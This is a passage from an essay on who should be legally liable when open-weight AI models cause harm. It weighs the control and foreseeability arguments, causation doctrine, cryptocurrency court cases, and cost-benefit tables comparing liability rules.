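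Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the free website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that whoever controlled a choice should answer for it. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, which it keeps private until a fix is ready. He would likewise hold model developers responsible for training, testing and release; product builders for the data and tools they connect to a model; and users for deliberate misuse.

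Slater likewise does not want to exempt open developers from regulation, but objects to rules that would broadly require them to monitor and control what others do. Many harms depend on where and how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

In a statement to the US Senate, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. He argued that regulators can identify the dangers of a blender, but that it is hard to regulate motors sensibly without knowing what they are for. In *Keep open source free*, he calls for good rules on applications, such as a medical device that uses a general-purpose model, but opposes regulating the underlying technology. Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, says that a model's creator can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can (quoted in Willison, 2024).

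By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose premature restrictions, partly because people defending computer networks need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter concerns regulation and does not discuss who should compensate an injured person. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI had signed, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not. Buytaert reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. Amodei supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models,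 whether open or closed.

Economic theory supports the argument better than the example of the swimmer does. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law can often do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In Case B, that is probably the university. It could have tested its fine-tuned model on a few hundred old patient records, while the developer would have had to anticipate every version that any hospital might make.

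The same theory favours the teenager in Case A, because the developer can test the original model once for everybody, while a family can hardly test it at all. In Case C, the criminal could have avoided the harm at no expense by not attacking, but the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone nobody can find. A court that wants to reduce such attacks has to consider others who might be able to prevent them, such as the developer and the company that owns the network.

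### The developer had control when it released the weights

Someone who drops a brick from a bridge cannot stop it in mid-air, but could have held on to it. A developer, too, had complete control over the weights until it published them. The first premise of the control argument is plausible if it means that people answer only for harm they could have prevented at some point. On that reading, the developer's lack of control after release doesn't support the conclusion. If the premise requires control at the moment of injury, it would excuse both the person on the bridge and Buick, which had no control over MacPherson's car when the wheel broke.

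Buytaert largely accepts this. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release "could be the last ...". He would let a government block publication given clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly grave harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

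A defender of the control argument can answer that the developer had only crude control at release. The developer could have stopped the criminal in Case C by withholding the weights, but that would have also denied them to every hospital, school and start-up that wanted them. There are many lawful users. By August 2025, people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

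This is a good reason not to condemn every release that someone later misuses. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that the developer could have prevented the harm and claims that prevention would have been too great a burden. A court can weigh that burden against the danger, as it does in any negligence case. The developer also had choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as filtering the training data or delaying the release while outsiders tested the model.

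Ng's comparison has a similar limit. It works well when the danger comes from the product around the model, as it may when a hospital relies on an untested diagnosis. The criminal in Case C does not need anyone to build a dangerous product, because the ability to find weaknesses in networks comes with the weights. A court also does not have to choose between regulating technology and regulating applications. An article on Lawfare favours negligence law because such law focuses on the people who create and manage AI systems and on whether they took care.

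### The argument from foreseeability

The opposing argument can also be set out in three steps:

1. People answer for harm they could foresee when they acted.
2. A developer that publishes capable weights can foresee that someone will misuse them.
3. The developer therefore answers for the misuse.

The second premise is hard to dispute. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss alone from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards. They object that each developer now decides alone whether a model is safe enough to publish. In an earlier report, Özcan and colleagues argued that release should depend on demonstrated safety. They call for common standards but do not propose that developers pay for all misuse.

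Developers also confidently predict how their models will benefit medicine, education and the economy. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against accepting that developers can predict these benefits accurately but cannot predict harm. The point is fair, although general benefits are easier to predict than a particular crime. A developer can know that thousands of programmers will save time without knowing which company a criminal will attack.

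The first premise, that foreseeing misuse is enough to make a developer responsible for it, is much too broad. It would make almost every maker of a useful product liable for its customers' crimes. The makers of kitchen knives, cars and chemistry textbooks all foresee some misuse, and hardly anyone thinks they should pay for all of it.

One argument for treating AI models differently is the severity of the harm they could enable. One person with a knife can usually hurt only a few people, while one person with a model that explains how to make and spread a dangerous virus might kill thousands. This justifies more care over models that give such help, but it does not distinguish most open models from cars, which kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Society relies heavily on driving tests, insurance and traffic police for car safety, not on manufacturers alone.

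Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do, can support either reducing or extending the developer's duty. A model no more useful to criminals than last year's free models adds little risk, like one more chemistry textbook in a library. But the added risk is large when a model lets beginners do what previously took a team of experts, even if its developer describes it as just another general-purpose tool.

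Irreversibility is a weaker argument than it first appears. A manufacturer cannot recall its knives from criminals, nobody can withdraw a textbook once people have scanned it, and publishing a poem is irreversible but harmless. Irreversibility does make mistakes more serious, though. The developer of a hosted model can discover a danger after release and correct it within days, while the developer of an open model has to live with whatever it overlooked. The open model's developer therefore has more reason to spend another month testing when it is unsure.

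These replies support the narrower premise that a developer should answer for harm if it could foresee a specific, serious danger and released the model without taking reasonable care to guard against it. That description does not fit the maker of an ordinary kitchen knife or the developers of most small language models.

### When someone else chooses to do the harm

Many people would still feel that the criminal in Case C is responsible for the attack and the developer is not. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of this intuition in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose one person carelessly drops a lit cigarette in a wood, and the flames are about to die out when another person deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré would say the second person caused the forest fire. In their view, a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who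 means to exploit the situation normally breaks the causal connection between the first person's conduct and the harm.

Their account explains why the three example cases feel so different. The teenager in Case A was young and in distress, so the decision to self-harm was not fully free. The university in Case B acted freely, but did not know that its model would miss the illness and did not want the patient to get worse. Only the criminal in Case C freely chose to do harm.

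Hart and Honoré thought, however, that a deliberate wrong does not excuse someone who should have guarded against it, such as a hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room. In Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator left an English house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and had to pay for the jewellery that a thief stole. Likewise, the criminal's free choice in Case C would not by itself excuse a developer that had skipped its hacking tests.

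It is harder to decide how much the developer must do to guard against the user's choice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes that a developer should be able to blame a user who got round its safeguards only if the method was sophisticated, because otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame the people who defeat them. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but it would leave the developer of an open-weight model with almost no defence, since anyone can download a version that someone else has already stripped of its refusals. A fairer test would be based on what the developer can influence, such as whether it measured what the stripped version could do.

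### Bitcoin, Tornado Cash and software nobody can recall

Courts have already had to decide what the developers of some cryptocurrency software owe others when they cannot recall the software, or say they cannot. The cases concern areas of law other than negligence, but control was central to each.

Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, claimed that hackers had stolen its keys to bitcoin worth about $4 billion. It sued the developers who maintain the software of several bitcoin networks, seeking to make them write an update that would move the coins to a new address. The developers replied that they belonged to a large and changing group of contributors with no such power, and that the people whose computers run the network would refuse to install the update if they published it.

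A judge dismissed the claim before trial, but an appeals court revived it. In *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*, Birss (2023) thought it arguable that the developers owed the owners a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes when looking after someone else's property. His reasoning rested on the developers' continuing control. Only people with the right passwords could change the official software, so an owner who wrote a repair could not install it without the developers' agreement. The power to stop everyone else from fixing a fault might bring a duty to fix it. Birss stressed that the court had not decided whether the duty existed, because the facts about control were in dispute. Tulip dropped the case in 2024, so the question is still undecided.

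A developer of open weights does not have that much power. Anyone who holds a copy may repair it without asking, so the developer has not taken charge of other people's property in this way. The case supports a duty to look after what a developer still controls, such as its download page, but not copies on strangers' computers.

Tornado Cash mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that observers cannot tell who paid whom. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the core programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the service in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and several users sued. In Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the users. The statute let the Treasury block a foreigner's property, and the judges reasoned that nobody could own programs that nobody could alter or keep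 others from using. They recognised that criminals would go on using the programs, but left it to Congress to change the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Giving up control did not protect Roman Storm, one of the service's founders, from prosecution. Prosecutors emphasised the money the founders expected to make and what they had kept, including the website customers used to reach the programs. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. In September Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Soon after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said prosecutors would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software if the developer had no custody or control of users' money.

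Downloaded weights resemble the core programs, while a developer's own app or hosted version resembles the website. On that comparison, *Van Loon* suggests that legal powers that depend on ownership or control may not apply to downloaded copies, and Storm's conviction suggests that a developer can still be held responsible for the parts it runs. But juries don't give reasons, and running an unlicensed business is a very different wrong from carelessly injuring someone. None of these courts had to decide whether it was careless to make a program unstoppable, which is the most important question for open weights.

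### An example with numbers

Losing control of a model can reduce what the developer is able to do after release and increase what it should do beforehand.

Suppose a model would cause $100 million in expected harm if its developer took no precautions. Monitoring users costs $10 million and prevents $80 million of the harm, but is possible only if the developer hosts the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data costs $15 million and halves whatever harm remains. The table adds the cost of the precautions to the remaining harm.

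| Precautions | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Monitoring | 10 + 20 = 30 | Not possible |
| Filtering | 15 + 50 = 65 | 15 + 50 = 65 |
| Both | 10 + 15 + 10 = 35 | Not possible |

If the developer hosts the model, monitoring reduces the harm to 20. Filtering would prevent another 10 but cost 15, so it isn't worth doing. If the developer publishes the weights, filtering prevents 50 for the same 15. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A developer could therefore be negligent for skipping the filter before an open release, even though skipping it would be reasonable for a hosted model.

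Even with the filter, the open model costs 65 and the hosted one 30, so publishing makes sense for society only if it brings at least 35 in benefits that hosting would not, such as privacy for hospitals, independent research and lower prices.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the danger is hacking, where researchers have not shown that filtering works, the open model might cause close to 100 in harm, and publication would have to bring benefits of 70. But only the harm that the model adds should count. If people could do 90 of the 100 with existing free models, the added harm would be 10. Neither precaution would then be worth taking, and publishing would be no more dangerous than hosting.

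### What each rule would encourage

Developers respond to their own gains and losses, so their choices may differ from what is best for society. Suppose that publishing the same model brings benefits of 50. The developer receives 20, perhaps from new customers for its paid services, and other people receive the remaining 30.

| Rule | Developer's cost of hosting | Developer's result from publishing | What the developer does | Net cost to society |
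|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability ends at release | 10 | Gains 20 | Publishes without filtering | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| The developer pays for all harm | 30 | Loses 45 | Hosts | 30 |
| The developer pays only if careless | 10 | Gains 5 | Filters, then publishes | 65 − 50 = 15 |

If liability ended at release, the developer would save money by giving up control and would have no financial reason to filter its training data. This could also hurt other companies, even those that had tested their models carefully. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

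Unlimited liability has the opposite fault, because the developer would pay for all of the harm and receive less than half of the benefit. It would therefore keep the model on its servers even though publication would be better for society. Supporters of open weights have long worried about this. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, predicts in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that making developers of general-purpose tools pay for misuse would leave AI development to the largest companies. Willison quotes Howard predicting the same. AI Frontiers adds that uncertain rules hurt open developers most, because they can't monitor and restrict their models to satisfy a court, as a company that hosts its model can.

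Their concern is reasonable, but it applies mainly to liability without fault or to very vague standards. Ordinary negligence law has never exempted open weights, and companies have continued to publish larger and more capable models. This is only mildly reassuring, because no court appears to have ordered one of these companies to pay for an injury, and a first large award might change their behaviour quickly.

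Negligence does best in the example, but it has weaknesses that the table does not show. A careful developer would not have to pay for the remaining harm of 50, so victims would bear it unless they could recover the money from users. Judges would also have to examine the decision to publish, not just the filtering. If publication brought benefits of only 25, and 20 of them still went to the developer, the developer would want to filter and publish even though society would be better off if it hosted the model. To discourage that, a court would have to find that publishing was itself careless, but nobody has a reliable way to quantify the benefits of openness.

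Missing logs weaken the incentive further. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, a developer that skipped the filter would expect to pay 10 in damages, less than the 15 it saved.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a system of private governance be immune from tort claims over users' misuse. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model and for breaking statutes. Under a milder version, courts would presume that a participating developer was not at fault unless the injured person proved otherwise. The milder version seems better suited to open weights, because a developer could qualify through testing before release but could still be liable if it ignored an alarming result. Under complete immunity, the company in Case C would have a claim only against the criminal.

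Any rule based on what developers foresee may also make them less willing to look for risks. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, because a worrying test result can become evidence against them. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have discovered, but that is difficult when only the developers understand the newest models well enough to know what to test. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or credible independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate properly before anyone is hurt. AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions on open models, could accept requirements for outside evaluation before release and a written decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Required testing would remove a developer's incentive to avoid learning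 the results.
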